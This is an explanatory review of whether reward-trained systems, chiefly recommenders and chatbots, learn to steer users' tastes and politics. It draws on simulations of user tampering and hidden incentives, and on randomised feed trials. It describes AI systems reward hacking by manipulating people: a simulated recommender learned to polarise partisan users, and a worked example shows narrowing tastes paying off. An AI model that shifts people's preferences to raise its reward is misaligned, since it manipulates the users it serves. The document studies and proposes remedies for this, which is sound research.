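# Could an AI learn to steer people through shopping, law and politics?

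## What the claim says and how a system could learn to steer people

Many AI systems learn from what people do. An online shop's recommendation software learns from purchases, a video site's software learns from viewing time, and a chatbot may learn from user ratings. Such a system can score higher on these measures by serving people's existing wants better, or by changing people so that they buy, watch or approve more readily. Steering means changing what people do or want because the change raises the system's score, whether or not anyone intended it. The claim is that ordinary training could produce steering without anyone asking for it, and that it could work through shopping, law and politics, where people's choices affect money, rules and votes.

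The claim can mean two rather different things. One is that the system persuades people, as customers and voters. It shows them products, arguments and stories that lead them to want or believe something that raises its score.

In the training reading, the system trains people roughly as an owner trains a dog. Suppose a purchasing program places orders for a few million households, and a supplier's orders nearly stop for some weeks every time it haggles over terms. The supplier's managers only have to notice, perhaps without putting it into words, that haggling loses them orders. They need not believe anything else new. Plaintiffs who let a system guide whom they sue could have the same effect, and so could campaigners who send a legislator praise after one vote and a flood of complaints after another.

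### Learning from reward

Both readings rest on reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a system tries actions, receives a number called the reward after each one, and becomes more likely to repeat actions that brought a high reward. The rule it learns for choosing actions is the policy, and the environment is the part of the world that those actions affect and that the reward comes from. In *If We Succeed*, Stuart Russell (2022) outlines the procedure, in which the algorithm passes through states of the environment, collects the rewards that go with them, and updates either its estimate of each state's value or the policy itself. In Go, the states are positions on the board, and the reward comes from winning.

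In a recommender, the software that chooses which posts, videos or products each person sees, the person takes the place of the board. The state is whatever about the person affects the next click, such as their tastes and what they watched yesterday. The software can't observe tastes directly, but a record of past clicks can be a good enough substitute. If people with one kind of record click more than people with another, training assigns the first kind a higher value. It then also assigns more value to actions that tend to turn the second kind of record into the first. Nothing in the mathematics separates people from the parts of the environment that the system is free to change.

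How large that share is depends on the discount factor, a number from 0 to 1 that sets how much later reward counts against immediate reward. Training aims at the sum

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r₀ is the reward now, r₁ the reward one step later, and γ the discount factor. At γ = 0 only the present click matters. At γ = 0.9 a click ten steps away still counts for about a third of a click now.

Systems that learn this way often find routes to a high score that their designers did not foresee and would not have wanted. Researchers call this reward hacking. In *The Coming AI Hackers*, the security technologist Bruce Schneier (2021) describes a programmer who wanted his robot vacuum cleaner to stop bumping into furniture, so he rewarded it for not hitting its bumper sensors. It learned to drive backwards, because it had no sensors on the back. Changing the customer is another such route if the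 change raises the score.

The comparison to animal training goes back to operant conditioning, the shaping of behaviour by its consequences. A blog post from ABAI, the behaviour analysts' association, credits the psychologist B. F. Skinner with first identifying how it works. Ho et al. (2015), who study how people teach with rewards and punishments, trace reinforcement learning models of human and animal learning back to it. Their examples are parents who give stickers and a dog owner who scolds. In these cases, a human controls the rewards and the pupil's behaviour changes. When a recommender trains on clicks, people give the rewards, at least formally, and the software's behaviour changes.

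But a funny video or an approving reply is also rewarding, so people's habits may shift in return. A post on Towards Data Science discusses the idea that human brains run something like reinforcement learning. If so, the user and the platform are two learners acting on each other, and it is an open question whether their interests agree.

### Four conditions

Such training can produce steering only if four conditions hold at once. The reward must depend on what people do (dependence). The system's actions must reach those people (reach). Training must credit actions for their later effects (credit). People must change, and stay changed long enough for the change to increase the reward (persistence).

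Systems whose training goal depends on how people respond are easy to find. Xiaoice, a companion chatbot that began at Microsoft, is a clear example. *Artificial Influence* (Burtell and Woodside, 2023) reports that its makers explicitly optimise it for the number of conversational turns per session. It gets 23, while the makers' own study found an average of nine in text conversations between people. A system trained against a fixed answer key doesn't depend on people's responses in this way, however persuasive its answers may be.

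Whether a model can affect people depends on how it is deployed. A model that chooses today's feed can affect the people who see it, but the same model cannot affect anyone if it only predicts yesterday's clicks from a stored log and nobody sees its predictions.

Crediting actions with their later effects is harder, and many real systems may fail to do it. Kerry (2022), in *The reward function is already how well you manipulate humans*, worries about a company that trains a model to make advertisements so effective that 90 per cent of viewers buy. A commenter replies that YouTube's recommender is "quite weak" and does not plan far ahead. But later effects can still shape a recommender with a low discount factor, which gives them little weight. If a company runs two versions of a short-sighted recommender for six months each and keeps the one with more total viewing, the company itself is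 crediting each version with its later effects, even though neither version counted them.

The strongest doubts concern persistence. *Risks from AI persuasion*, a forum post that draws heavily on the ideas of the researcher Carl Shulman, cites evidence that only about 5 per cent of Americans switched between leaning Republican and leaning Democrat from 2011 to 2017. It also argues from evolution that simple tricks that work on everybody should be rare, because our ancestors lived among people who stood to gain from manipulating them.

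Measurement is also a problem. A company can easily ask people what they think right after a conversation. The post estimates that $100 million would pay for 30 million ten-minute chats with human raters at $20 an hour. But people may not believe what they say then, or may change their minds within a week. Training on these answers would produce systems that are good at influencing what people say right after a chat. Follow-up surveys would fix part of this, but would cost more. The post also argues that an effect need not be permanent if the person returns for another conversation before it wears off.

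### A worked example

Some invented numbers show how the conditions fit together. In a set of workshop slides, Franklin (2022) describes the pattern they illustrate: a recommender that offers a narrow selection makes its users more predictable, often without anyone intending it, and this benefits the recommender's owner.

Suppose a recommender serves a user with varied tastes, and each click is worth 1. When it shows a familiar item, the user clicks with probability 0.5 and their tastes don't change. When it pushes an item of one particular kind, the user clicks with probability only 0.3, but each showing has a 0.2 chance of narrowing their tastes. If their tastes narrow, the change is permanent, and the user then clicks on that kind of item with probability 0.8.

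With a discount factor of 0 the recommender should serve the familiar item, since 0.5 beats 0.3. With a discount factor of 0.9 the sum changes. Serving the familiar item for ever is worth 0.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 5.0. A user whose tastes have already narrowed is worth 0.8 / (1 − 0.9) = 8.0. Write V for the value of pushing until the tastes narrow. Each push brings 0.3 now, and then, discounted by 0.9, either the 8.0 (with probability 0.2) or another round of the same (with probability 0.8):

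V = 0.3 + 0.9 × (0.2 × 8.0 + 0.8 × V)

This gives V = 1.74 / 0.28, or about 6.21. Pushing wins.

| Discount factor | Always serve the familiar item | Push until tastes narrow |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| 0.7 | 1.67 | 1.53 |
| 0.8 | 2.50 | 2.61 |
| 0.9 | 5.00 | 6.21 |

The two policies break even at a discount factor of about 0.77, which corresponds to considering a little over four showings, so pushing doesn't require much foresight to be worthwhile. Narrowing the user takes five pushes on average, and each push loses 0.2 of a click, for a total loss of one click. The narrowed user then brings in an extra 0.3 of a click per showing.

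The recommender isn't given these probabilities, so it has to learn them by trial. At first a push looks like a mistake because it brings fewer clicks. But some of the users who received pushes now have records full of one kind of item, and they click four times out of five. The estimated value of such a record climbs towards 8.0. From then on, each time a push leads to such a record, training slightly raises the estimated value of pushing. The system can learn this only if it sometimes tries the pushed item.

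Pushing at once is also worth only 2 per cent more than showing the familiar item once more and pushing from then on (6.21 against 6.09). A learner with noisy data might need a great many users to detect this difference.

Small changes in the numbers undo the result. If a narrowed user drifts back to varied tastes with a probability above about 0.19 per showing, pushing no longer increases the total reward at 0.9. If narrowed users get bored and leave the service for good, a probability of about 0.035 per showing is enough to have the same effect, assuming that other users never leave. So a company that loses customers when it narrows their tastes has some protection against this kind of learning, as long as the losses reduce the reward.

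The example also doesn't show whether the user was harmed. The arithmetic is the same for someone who discovers opera because a recommender kept offering it and someone who gets drawn into conspiracy videos. Click rates can't show whether either case is manipulation, which depends on a disputed definition.

### Who has argued it, and who doubts it

Russell gave the persuasion reading its best-known form in a passage from his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, which Murray reprints in *Algorithms That Change Us*. Russell writes that social media algorithms are not particularly intelligent but directly influence billions of people. Their designers typically set them to maximise the probability of a click. Russell says the way to do this is to change people's preferences so that they become more predictable, rather than simply show them what they like. He adds that people with more extreme political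 views tend to be more predictable in what they click. On his account, the algorithm therefore learns to modify its environment, "in this case, the user's mind", to increase its own reward. He lists the resurgence of fascism and potentially the end of NATO among the consequences.

A more predictable user doesn't necessarily bring the algorithm more reward, so one step in this argument is a little too quick. A user who reliably clicks on nothing is perfectly predictable but brings no reward. The reward rises when the system can find items the user is likely to click. Predictability helps with that, but the worked example depends only on the click rate.

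The larger problem is whether this is happening now. The Effective Altruism Forum post *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?* accepts that a sufficiently sophisticated system must end up changing them, but questions whether current systems do. It argues that changing people is hard, so the gain from it might be too small to detect, or trivial compared with the gain from getting better at showing people what they already like.

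The worked example supports the second point. If better matching raises the click rate on familiar items from 0.5 to 0.63, serving them is again the better strategy, even at a discount factor of 0.9. The questioner also distinguishes a change in preference from a gain in information. For example, a user who learns that a channel exists and then watches its next ten videos may have wanted such a channel all along.

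A reply in the same discussion raises a doubt that I think goes deeper than the original. Training might have picked the same model even if extreme content did not make people more predictable, because extreme content also gets clicks straight away. In the example, suppose users click the pushed item with probability 0.6 from the start. A recommender with a discount factor of 0 would then push it too, and tastes would narrow just the same. The feed would look identical, but the narrowing would be a side effect, since it played no part in why training favoured the item. Evidence that people changed therefore does not by itself show that they were steered. Burtell and Woodside, who take the incentive seriously, wrote in 2023 that it remained unclear whether recommenders were altering preferences to make users easier to predict.

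Schneier's version of the claim is broader. He defines a hack as something that a system's rules allow but its designers neither intended nor anticipated, and he applies the word to tax codes, financial markets, legislation and human minds. He thinks recommenders have already produced the first generation of such hacks. In his account, they tried things, measured the results and did more of whatever raised engagement, until they were pushing extreme content that nobody had programmed them to push. He describes the learning mechanism clearly, but he treats as settled an empirical question that the forum discussion leaves open.

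He is more cautious about law and politics. He argues that an AI can only search for hacks where someone has put the rules in a form a computer can handle, set a goal and arranged feedback on progress. That makes finance the likely place to start, and he expected hacks of the legislative process to take a long time. Formal rules have become less necessary since he wrote, when GPT-3 was the prominent language model, because newer models can read statutes and letters in ordinary language. But an AI still needs feedback as much as it did then (the dependence condition again), and a parliament gives feedback slowly.

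### Learned steering and ordered influence

Schneier also distinguishes between hacks that somebody might instruct an AI to find and hacks that an AI might find "naturally, albeit inadvertently" while pursuing another goal, a distinction that much of the debate blurs. He considers the inadvertent kind more dangerous because people might never know it had happened.

In many worrying cases of influence, people decide what the system should get others to do. In *The Secrets of Surveillance Capitalism*, Shoshana Zuboff (2016) quotes the chief data scientist of an educational software company, who told her that everything the company did was meant to change people's behaviour at scale. Its staff identified good and bad behaviours and looked for ways to "reward the good and punish the bad". This is openly conditioning, but people chose which behaviours to change. Burtell and Woodside imagine a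 companion chatbot that answers a question about dinner by naming a restaurant that has paid for the mention. There too, a person chose the outcome that the chatbot was used to bring about.

In learned steering, the owner picks only a number to raise, such as clicks or sales, and the system learns in training which change in people raises it. Many cases will fall between this and steering that the owner ordered. A firm that tells a system to raise sales has ordered some kind of influence, but may still be surprised that the system does it by making customers anxious. A useful test is to call the steering learned if no one at the firm could have named the change in people before the system produced it. *Risks from AI persuasion* describes a mild case, in which companies that train on naive customer feedback will tend to get systems that tell people what they want to hear, even if no one set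 out to build a persuader.

### People as the ones in training

The training reading has far less support. The closest published example is in *What worries me about AI*, an essay by François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google. Chollet imagines an algorithm that controls who sees your posts. When you express a view that the algorithm works against, it shows the post only to people who hold the opposite view and will criticise it harshly. After enough of this, you are likely to move away from the view. This has the structure that the training reading needs, because the algorithm controls when the critics punish you and they need not know they are part of anything. However, Chollet's algorithm has a target view from the start, so his example is closer to ordered influence. Nobody appears to have published a version in which buyers, plaintiffs or campaigners do the rewarding and punishing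 and the system has learned by itself to direct them, so that version is best treated as a thought experiment.

The claim is coherent as a thought experiment. Boycotts and lawsuits already teach firms what to avoid, and a system that could decide when they happen would have some of the same power. But people are difficult to train because they try to work out why they are being rewarded or punished. Ho, Cushman and colleagues contrast two ideas of what a reward or punishment does. It may shape behaviour directly, or it may work as a message to a learner who reasons about what the teacher wants. A supplier who loses orders will probably ask why. If the managers guess the pattern, they may seek legal advice, or they may comply sooner than an animal trained the same way would.

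Working out which action caused an outcome is also much harder here than in a video feed. A recommender can measure a user's response within seconds and try again with a million others. A lawsuit takes years, a legislator votes on a given bill once or twice, and many other causes affect the outcome. A system would need either a very large number of similar targets, such as a buyer's thousands of small suppliers, or a model of people good enough to practise on beforehand.

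## Recommenders that learn from clicks and viewing time

Recommenders meet the first two conditions, dependence and reach, almost by definition, because they learn from what users do and choose what users see. Whether they gain anything by changing users depends on credit and persistence. Some of the evidence comes from companies' descriptions of their own systems, and much of the rest from simulations.

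### What YouTube and Facebook built

*Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System* (Chen, Beutel and colleagues, 2018) described a YouTube recommender that chose among millions of videos and learned with REINFORCE, an algorithm from 1992. In its textbook form, REINFORCE adds up the reward that followed each recorded choice, giving later reward less weight, and the larger the total, the more it raises the chance of making that choice again. If someone watches a cookery video and then six more videos, those six can count in the cookery video's favour, which is the kind of credit a recommender needs to learn to steer people.

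The YouTube system learned from logs of ordinary use, such as clicks and the time people spent on an item. These logs show only how people responded to what earlier versions of the recommender chose. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) recounts a small simulation of this problem. Ten items carry rewards from 1 to 10, and the old recommender shows the worst item ten times as often as the best. A learner that doesn't correct for this scores each item by multiplying its reward by how often it appeared. Item 5 then scores 30 and item 10 only 10, so the learner settles on the middling items. Dividing by how often the old recommender showed each item removes the distortion, and the learner finds item 10.

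YouTube ran live experiments as it added this correction and then a second one for recommending several videos at once. Each improved version became the baseline for the next test, so according to the survey, the gains can't be added together to get a total. Such comparisons also can't show whether the better version matched people more closely or changed them.

Correcting one recommendation at a time also ignores how recommenders can change people. The old recommender may have shaped the people in its logs, and a new one might lead people into situations that few logged users reached. *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (2026) describes a method that corrects for a sequence of recommendations together. For each step, it divides the new system's probability of making the logged choice by the old system's, then multiplies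 the results across steps. The product can grow quickly. If the new system is twice as likely as the old one to make each of ten logged choices, that record counts 1,024 times. Policies that would lead people into new situations are therefore among the hardest to learn from old logs.

Facebook reduced this problem by letting a system learn from its own choices. Its reinforcement learning platform, Horizon, trained a model to decide whether to send or drop each phone notification. Gauci, Conti and colleagues (2018), in *Horizon*, explain that the earlier software estimated how likely a person was to click on a notification, which missed effects that appeared much later. The new model was rewarded when the person interacted with things or was active on Facebook, and penalized for sending notifications. It learned one value for sending and another for dropping, and sent the notification if the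 value of sending was higher by more than a threshold. An automatic controller adjusted that threshold to keep the proportions sent and dropped roughly the same as under the old system, so the model's gains should not have come simply from sending more.

The model retrained each day on data from the people it had been notifying. In a live test, it at first performed about as well as the old system, then outperformed it. Gauci and colleagues call the improvement in activity and "meaningful interactions" significant but give no percentage. Before any deployment, offline estimates on one Facebook dataset put a new policy's total reward at 1.5 to 1.8 times that of the system it would replace.

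A second model, for people who run Facebook pages, learned from several weeks of records, which may be long enough for a habit to form. It raised the company's daily, weekly and monthly measures without lowering the quality of the notifications. Some of the gain probably came from matching, or picking out people who respond to reminders. Some may also have come from getting people used to checking their pages, but the published results don't separate the two effects.

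Horizon also includes a tool that checks whether a problem suits reinforcement learning. It looks for a feature of the state that depends on the system's actions and also predicts reward. If it finds none, engineers can use a simpler method that only estimates the return from each action. In a recommender, many features of the state describe the user, so a problem may pass the check because the system can change its users in a way that increases its reward. But the feature might also be harmless, such as how many notifications the person has already had that day.

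### How a short-sighted learner finds the incentive

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) showed in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* that a recommender can still learn to change its users when it is trained with a discount factor of 0, a precaution meant to remove any reason to invest in changing them. They call an incentive hidden if the learner would not act on it however long it trained, and they looked for changes in training that lead the learner to act on it. They focused on the incentive to change the people a system will later face. A news site can do this by altering its readers' interests, or by driving some readers away so that those who stay are easier to predict.

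One of their tests is a game that a learner plays against its own previous move, with these rewards:

| Last round | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −½ | −1 |
| Cooperated | ½ | 0 |

Defecting always raises the reward in the present round by ½ and lowers the reward in the next by 1. Cooperation is the warning sign here, because it means giving up reward now to improve later conditions. A learner with a discount factor of 0 should defect. Krueger and colleagues found that learners trained with REINFORCE alone nearly always defected.

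The results changed with population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and periodically replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Each learner still trained only on the present round, but in large populations they often cooperated. A learner that happens to cooperate meets better conditions, so it scores higher when the learners are compared and gets copied. The company in the earlier example selected in much the same way when it kept the better of its two recommenders.

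Cooperation also appeared when copying took place after every round, so selection over longer periods wasn't the whole explanation. A learner that cooperates now probably also cooperated in the previous round, so it tends to be receiving the benefit when the learners are compared.

This second route doesn't need a population. Krueger and colleagues also tried Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of what each action is worth, again with a discount factor of 0. In three runs out of five, the learner went on cooperating 80 to 90 per cent of the time. If it had cooperated on half of its previous moves and defected on the other half, defecting would earn 0 on average and cooperating −½, so it would defect. But when a learner usually repeats its previous move, it mostly defects after defecting, which earns −½, and cooperates after cooperating, which earns 0, so its estimate for cooperating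 can stay higher.

Recommenders that retrain on their own recent data could fall into a similar pattern. Suppose a feed has pushed cycling videos at someone all month, and the person has come to like them. Today's cycling video gets a click, so even a system that ignores the future learns to rate recommending it highly, though the click is partly an effect of the earlier recommendations. The game has only two moves and one player, so it can't show how often this happens in a real feed.

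Krueger and colleagues also built a toy news site. Showing readers an article always raised their interest in its topic, and they used the site more when the top article suited them better. The recommender was a small neural network that predicted which article the reader would click. With population-based training, its accuracy rose faster, and readers' interests shifted faster and further. The mix of readers typically collapsed to a single type within a few hundred steps. The extra shift appeared only in recommenders that were more than 60 per cent accurate. Below that level, population-based training led to less shift than ordinary training, perhaps because weak predictors had easier ways to improve.

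### What far-sighted recommenders learned

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, studied a recommender that takes later reward into account. To define user tampering, they compare the recommender's behavior with what it would do in an imaginary world where recommendations never change anyone's preferences. A recommender exploits tampering if, in some situation, it recommends something that the same training would not have led it to recommend in that world. The definition therefore excludes the side effects of a feed that shows extreme videos only because they get immediate clicks.

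Kasirzadeh and Evans simulated a recommender that made 30 recommendations to each of five users, choosing each time between a left-wing, a centrist and a right-wing source. The users were one strongly left-wing person, one strongly right-wing person, two moderates and a centrist. The strongly left-wing user began with a 0.4 probability of clicking on left-wing posts and a 0.1 probability of clicking on any others. The strongly right-wing user began with the same probabilities for right-wing posts and all others. Each post from the opposing side made a partisan user more likely to click on posts from their own side afterwards, up to a maximum probability of 0.75. Kasirzadeh and Evans based this rule on studies in which exposure to opposing views sometimes hardened people's opinions.

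The recommender learned a three-stage strategy. For roughly the first quarter of the session, it showed a left-wing user mostly left-wing and centrist posts, and the user's clicks showed which way they leaned. In the second quarter it showed mainly right-wing posts, which this user rarely clicked. In the second half it showed left-wing posts, which the user was now more likely to click. It did the reverse with right-wing users, and it showed the centrist user centrist posts. It followed the same stages with users it had not been trained on.

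The strategy may not have earned much extra reward, though. A crude rule that recommended at random for the first third of the session, then stuck with the most successful source, earned a similar amount. Kasirzadeh and Evans think this adds to the concern, because training repeatedly produced the manipulative policy when a milder one would have done about as well. It could equally mean that steering made little difference to reward in this simulation. The comparison is slightly confounded, because the random rule also polarises partisan users a little by showing them about three opposing posts in the first ten. Retraining the recommender with users whose preferences stay fixed, as in the imaginary world of the definition, would be a better test of how much reward comes from tampering.

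Kasirzadeh and Evans used a simple form of Q-learning that provably converges on the best policy. The deep-learning versions that suit large platforms have no such guarantee, so they might learn a harmless policy even when a manipulative one scores higher.

Carroll, Dragan, Russell and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, found a similar incentive with a different learning algorithm and a different model of users. Each user's taste is a direction on a circle, and an item is worth more to the user the closer it lies to that direction. Over ten steps, users drift towards tastes that they expect the feed to satisfy. Users choose less randomly when their tastes lie in either of two regions of the circle, so a recommender can get more engagement from them there. The far-sighted recommender drove users' tastes towards one spot, and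 a short-sighted one had a similar but weaker effect.

### Taking the incentive away

One remedy is to keep a learner from benefiting from the changes it causes in people. Krueger and colleagues tried rotating learners through separate copies of the game, so that any later reward from one learner's choices went to the next learner. This brought cooperation down to nearly its ordinary level in the game but did not work well on the toy news site.

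Another idea is to reward the recommender according to a model of what the user wanted beforehand, instead of what the user clicks now. Kasirzadeh and Evans point out that people also change of their own accord. Someone who becomes interested in politics would keep getting a feed built for their old tastes.

Carroll and colleagues propose a penalty that tries to allow for natural changes in taste. They score the items a user chose in three ways: by the user's tastes at the time, which is ordinary engagement; by the tastes the user started with; and by the tastes the user would have developed with a random feed, which stands in for natural change. The penalised recommender trains on all three scores with equal weight.

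| Recommender | By tastes at the time | By starting tastes | By tastes under a random feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Far-sighted | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Short-sighted, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Far-sighted, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The plain far-sighted recommender got the most engagement, but people with their original tastes would have got nothing from the items it led them to choose. With the penalty, they would have got something from their choices, but engagement fell. Carroll and colleagues describe the fall as slight. It was about 30 per cent compared with the plain far-sighted recommender, which might matter to a company that depends on advertising, but only about 8 per cent compared with the plain short-sighted one.

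A random feed is also an odd model of how tastes change naturally, since nobody lives with one. Carroll and colleagues offer it as an approximation, and they accept that their list of safe changes is incomplete and that they will sometimes penalize harmless ones. For example, the recommender is penalized when someone acquires a taste that they are glad to have but would never have found in a random feed.

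Companies can't observe tastes directly, so Carroll and colleagues trained a neural network to infer them from 7,500 records of what simulated users had seen and chosen. They then trained new recommenders on the network's imitation of the users. The penalty still worked, with a combined score of 15.52 against 3.36 without it. The network was less reliable for evaluating recommenders. It scored the plain far-sighted recommender from the table at 8.91 instead of the true 6.33, so a company relying on it would have underestimated the problem. It still scored that recommender well below the penalised one.

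### What a simulated user can show

A simulated user changes only in the ways its designer programmed. Krueger and colleagues acknowledge that the shift in their news site happens "by construction", and Carroll and colleagues say they chose a set-up in which a far-sighted recommender would act on its incentive. Kasirzadeh and Evans assumed that opposing posts polarise people, and their recommender then used such posts to polarise people. It would have learned something else if they had assumed that opposing posts soften people's views.

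The usual reply is that a simulation tests the incentive, and other research must measure the size of the effect. This reply has some merit. Nobody programmed the recommender to find out a user's politics first or to treat the centrist differently, and it wasn't obvious that a learner with a discount factor of 0 would give up immediate reward for later gains. These findings about learning algorithms should carry over to any users who respond roughly as the designers assumed.

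But whether real platforms have this incentive depends on the size of the effect. In the worked example, the incentive disappeared once narrowed tastes faded a little too quickly. A session of 30 posts leaves little time for an effect to wear off or for a bored user to leave the site. So the simulations can show that a capable learner would exploit a certain kind of user, but researchers still need to find out whether real users are like that.

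Carroll and colleagues propose a method that could help here, since it mainly needs records of what people saw and chose, which platforms have plenty of. It also needs an assumption about how tastes lead to choices, and preferably logs from many different recommenders. They tested it only on simulated users. They expect that real people change in more complicated ways, partly through their beliefs about the world, and might require far more data. They wrote in 2022 that the extent of manipulative influence in practice "has yet to be measured".

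### Are people becoming easier to predict?

Russell's narrower claim, that algorithms make people more predictable, has its own literature. *How to "Improve" Prediction Using Behavior Modification* (Shmueli and Tafti, 2020) quotes him and explains how this could benefit a platform. A prediction error is the gap between what a model predicted and what the person did. Data scientists normally shrink the gap by improving the prediction and treat the behaviour as given. A platform can also shrink it by pushing the person towards the prediction.

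The standard formula for the expected squared error has three parts:

expected error = σ² + bias² + variance

Bias is the model's systematic error, variance is the error from limited data, and σ² is the randomness in the behaviour. Better models and more data reduce bias and variance but not σ². A platform can also reduce σ² by influencing behaviour. It could even hide a bad model by making its wrong forecasts come true.

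Some platforms sell predictions, or services built on them, and Shmueli and Tafti give an example of how this could harm the buyer. The maker of a stress-reduction app gets a platform's predictions of which users are at high risk of mental illness. The app maker wants to lower those users' stress, but the platform's predictions will look most accurate if they become ill.

Much depends on whether a recommender is rewarded for predicting clicks accurately or for getting more of them. If someone clicks with probability p, the randomness in their clicking is p(1 − p), which is largest when p is one half. A system rewarded for accuracy therefore gains as much from a person who clicks 10 per cent of the time as from one who clicks 90 per cent of the time. Getting more clicks from a person can make them harder to predict. If their click probability rises from 0.3 to 0.5, the randomness rises from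 0.21 to 0.25.

Facebook's notification model was rewarded for activity, so more predictable users would have increased its reward only as far as they were also more active. The toy news site is closer to Russell's claim, because its recommenders were trained for accuracy and population-based training selected the most accurate ones. The simulation by Carroll and colleagues can't be used to test the claim, because they built the link between predictability and engagement into it.

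There is little data on real people here. Shmueli and Tafti say they do not aim to offer new evidence, and the simulations involved no real users. A rise in a platform's accuracy over the years wouldn't show that its users had become more predictable, because its models and datasets would probably have improved as well. A platform could test whether its feed has this effect by giving a random group of users a shuffled feed for several months. It would then show these users and everyone else the same new items, and compare how well models trained on equal amounts of data predict each group's clicks. If users of the ordinary feed were easier to predict, Russell would be right that recommenders make people more predictable. Showing that training had favoured those recommenders because they had this effect would take a further experiment.

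## What changing a feed does to people

Evidence of how much feeds change people has to come from experiments on real people, not simulations. Several research teams have randomly assigned thousands of volunteers to different feeds and then compared the groups. Because the assignment is random, a later difference between the groups is probably an effect of the feed. The largest trials took place in the United States and measured political opinions, often around an election. They offer much less evidence about whether a feed can change someone's taste in clothes or music.

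### What people saw and how long they stayed

The simplest change is to remove the ranking. In *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) did this during the 2020 US election in cooperation with Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram. They moved a random sample of consenting users to a chronological feed, which shows the newest posts first. These users spent substantially less time on both platforms than users who kept the ranked feed. They also saw more political posts and more posts from untrustworthy sources, but on Facebook they saw fewer posts with slurs or uncivil language.

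Facebook's ranking therefore seemed to protect people from unreliable sources while exposing them to more abuse. The protection may have been partly temporary. *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, a critique of the trial, describes emergency changes Facebook made to its feed after the election to slow false claims about voter fraud. These changes reduced the misinformation in the ranked feed, and Guess and colleagues did not account for them.

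*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial run without X's help, which was possible because X let users choose between a chronological feed and an algorithmic one. The researchers paid active US users to stay on one feed or the other, chosen at random, for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023, and 4,965 people completed the final survey. Some also ran a browser extension that recorded the first 100 posts each feed would show them. Posts in the algorithmic feed had 13,212 likes on average, against 2,781 in the chronological one. The algorithmic feed had a smaller share of posts from news outlets (11 per cent against 27) and a larger share from political activists (27 per cent against 22). It also had more conservative posts (17.1 per cent against 14.6) and slightly more liberal ones (33 per cent against 32).

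Northwestern University's *Detox for social media* (2026) describes a trial by the university's researchers on Bluesky, a social network that allows custom feeds, so they could write the algorithms themselves. They gave 2,000 people one of three feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 election. According to the report, the feed that ranked posts by engagement had its largest effects on moral outrage and political content, which rose by roughly 37 per cent before the election and nearly 80 per cent after it, compared with a chronological feed. This feed also made people worse at judging what others consider acceptable to post.

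The third Bluesky feed reduced the influence of the politically extreme accounts that engagement ranking tends to amplify. Kellogg Insight's *Can we take the doom out of scrolling* explains that this feed did not filter posts for controversial content or try to balance political views. People who got it saw fewer toxic posts than people on the engagement feed, and after the election they reported enjoying Bluesky more, a gain that a system trained on clicks would have missed.

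In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) tested five new rankings on Facebook, Reddit and X at once. Their 9,386 volunteers installed a browser extension that changed their feeds between September 2024 and February 2025. Two rankings moved up posts that showed qualities such as compassion or reasoning, and one of them also moved insults and outrage down. Another two replaced political posts, one with posts likely to interest both Republicans and Democrats and the other with posts that contradicted stereotypes of the two parties. The last added news from 95 outlets.

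Averaged over the five rankings, active time fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit, but rose by 0.32 on X. The rise suggests that X's own feed was not the best possible one for keeping people on the site, perhaps because X trains it for something other than active minutes. The extension worked only on desktop computers, so it could not measure whether people used X less on their phones in return.

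### Whether opinions moved

Most of these trials measured affective polarisation, which is hostility towards the other party, or the gap between people's feelings about the two parties. Researchers usually ask people to rate their warmth towards each party on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 to 100 degrees.

Guess and colleagues found that the chronological feed had no detectable effect on polarisation or political attitudes. Other trials in the same collaboration with Meta reduced posts from like-minded sources or removed reshared posts, and neither change affected attitudes (Niskanen Center, *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?*). Garcia (2023) wrote in *Influence of Facebook algorithms on political polarization tested*, a commentary in *Nature*, that the results showed the limits of changing feeds to reduce polarisation.

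Those trials tested milder feeds. In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) instead made some feeds more one-sided, in four experiments with nearly 9,000 people. They built a site that looked like YouTube, filled it with real videos and controlled what it recommended. On YouTube itself, recommendations and viewing habits affect each other, so it's hard to tell which is driving the other. The more partisan recommendations had no detectable polarising effect. But participants watched for an average of only 23 minutes before the survey, according to the University of Pennsylvania, so the experiments tested only the effect of a single sitting.

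Trials that targeted hostile posts had more success. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) used a language model to check political posts on X for eight signs of hostility to opponents or to democracy, such as support for political violence, and flagged any post that showed at least four. The trial lasted ten days in the summer of 2024, with the feeds unchanged for the first three, and 1,256 people completed it. Each person took part in one of two experiments, both of which used a browser extension to change the feeds of a randomly chosen group. The extension pushed flagged posts far down the feed in the first experiment, which had 727 people, and added flagged posts in the second, which had 529.

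People who saw fewer hostile posts ended up 2.11 degrees warmer towards the other party than their control group. The 95 per cent interval, a range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, was 0.15 to 4.06. People who saw more hostile posts ended up 2.48 degrees colder (0.17 to 4.79). The final version, *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, published in *Science* in November 2025, reports a shift of two points and no detectable difference between the parties. Most participants said they noticed no change in their experience of X, so they probably weren't just giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

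The two effects were about equal, even though one change cut people's exposure to hostile posts by 91 per cent and the other raised it by only 23 per cent. A few extra hostile posts high in the feed may have as much effect as dozens further down. But the uncertainty intervals for both effects almost reach zero, so the match may also be luck. The effects on mood were clearer but shorter-lived. In surveys inside the feed, people who saw fewer hostile posts rated their anger about 5 points lower on a 100-point scale, and people who saw more rated it about 5 points higher. The survey after the trial found no reliable difference in emotions.

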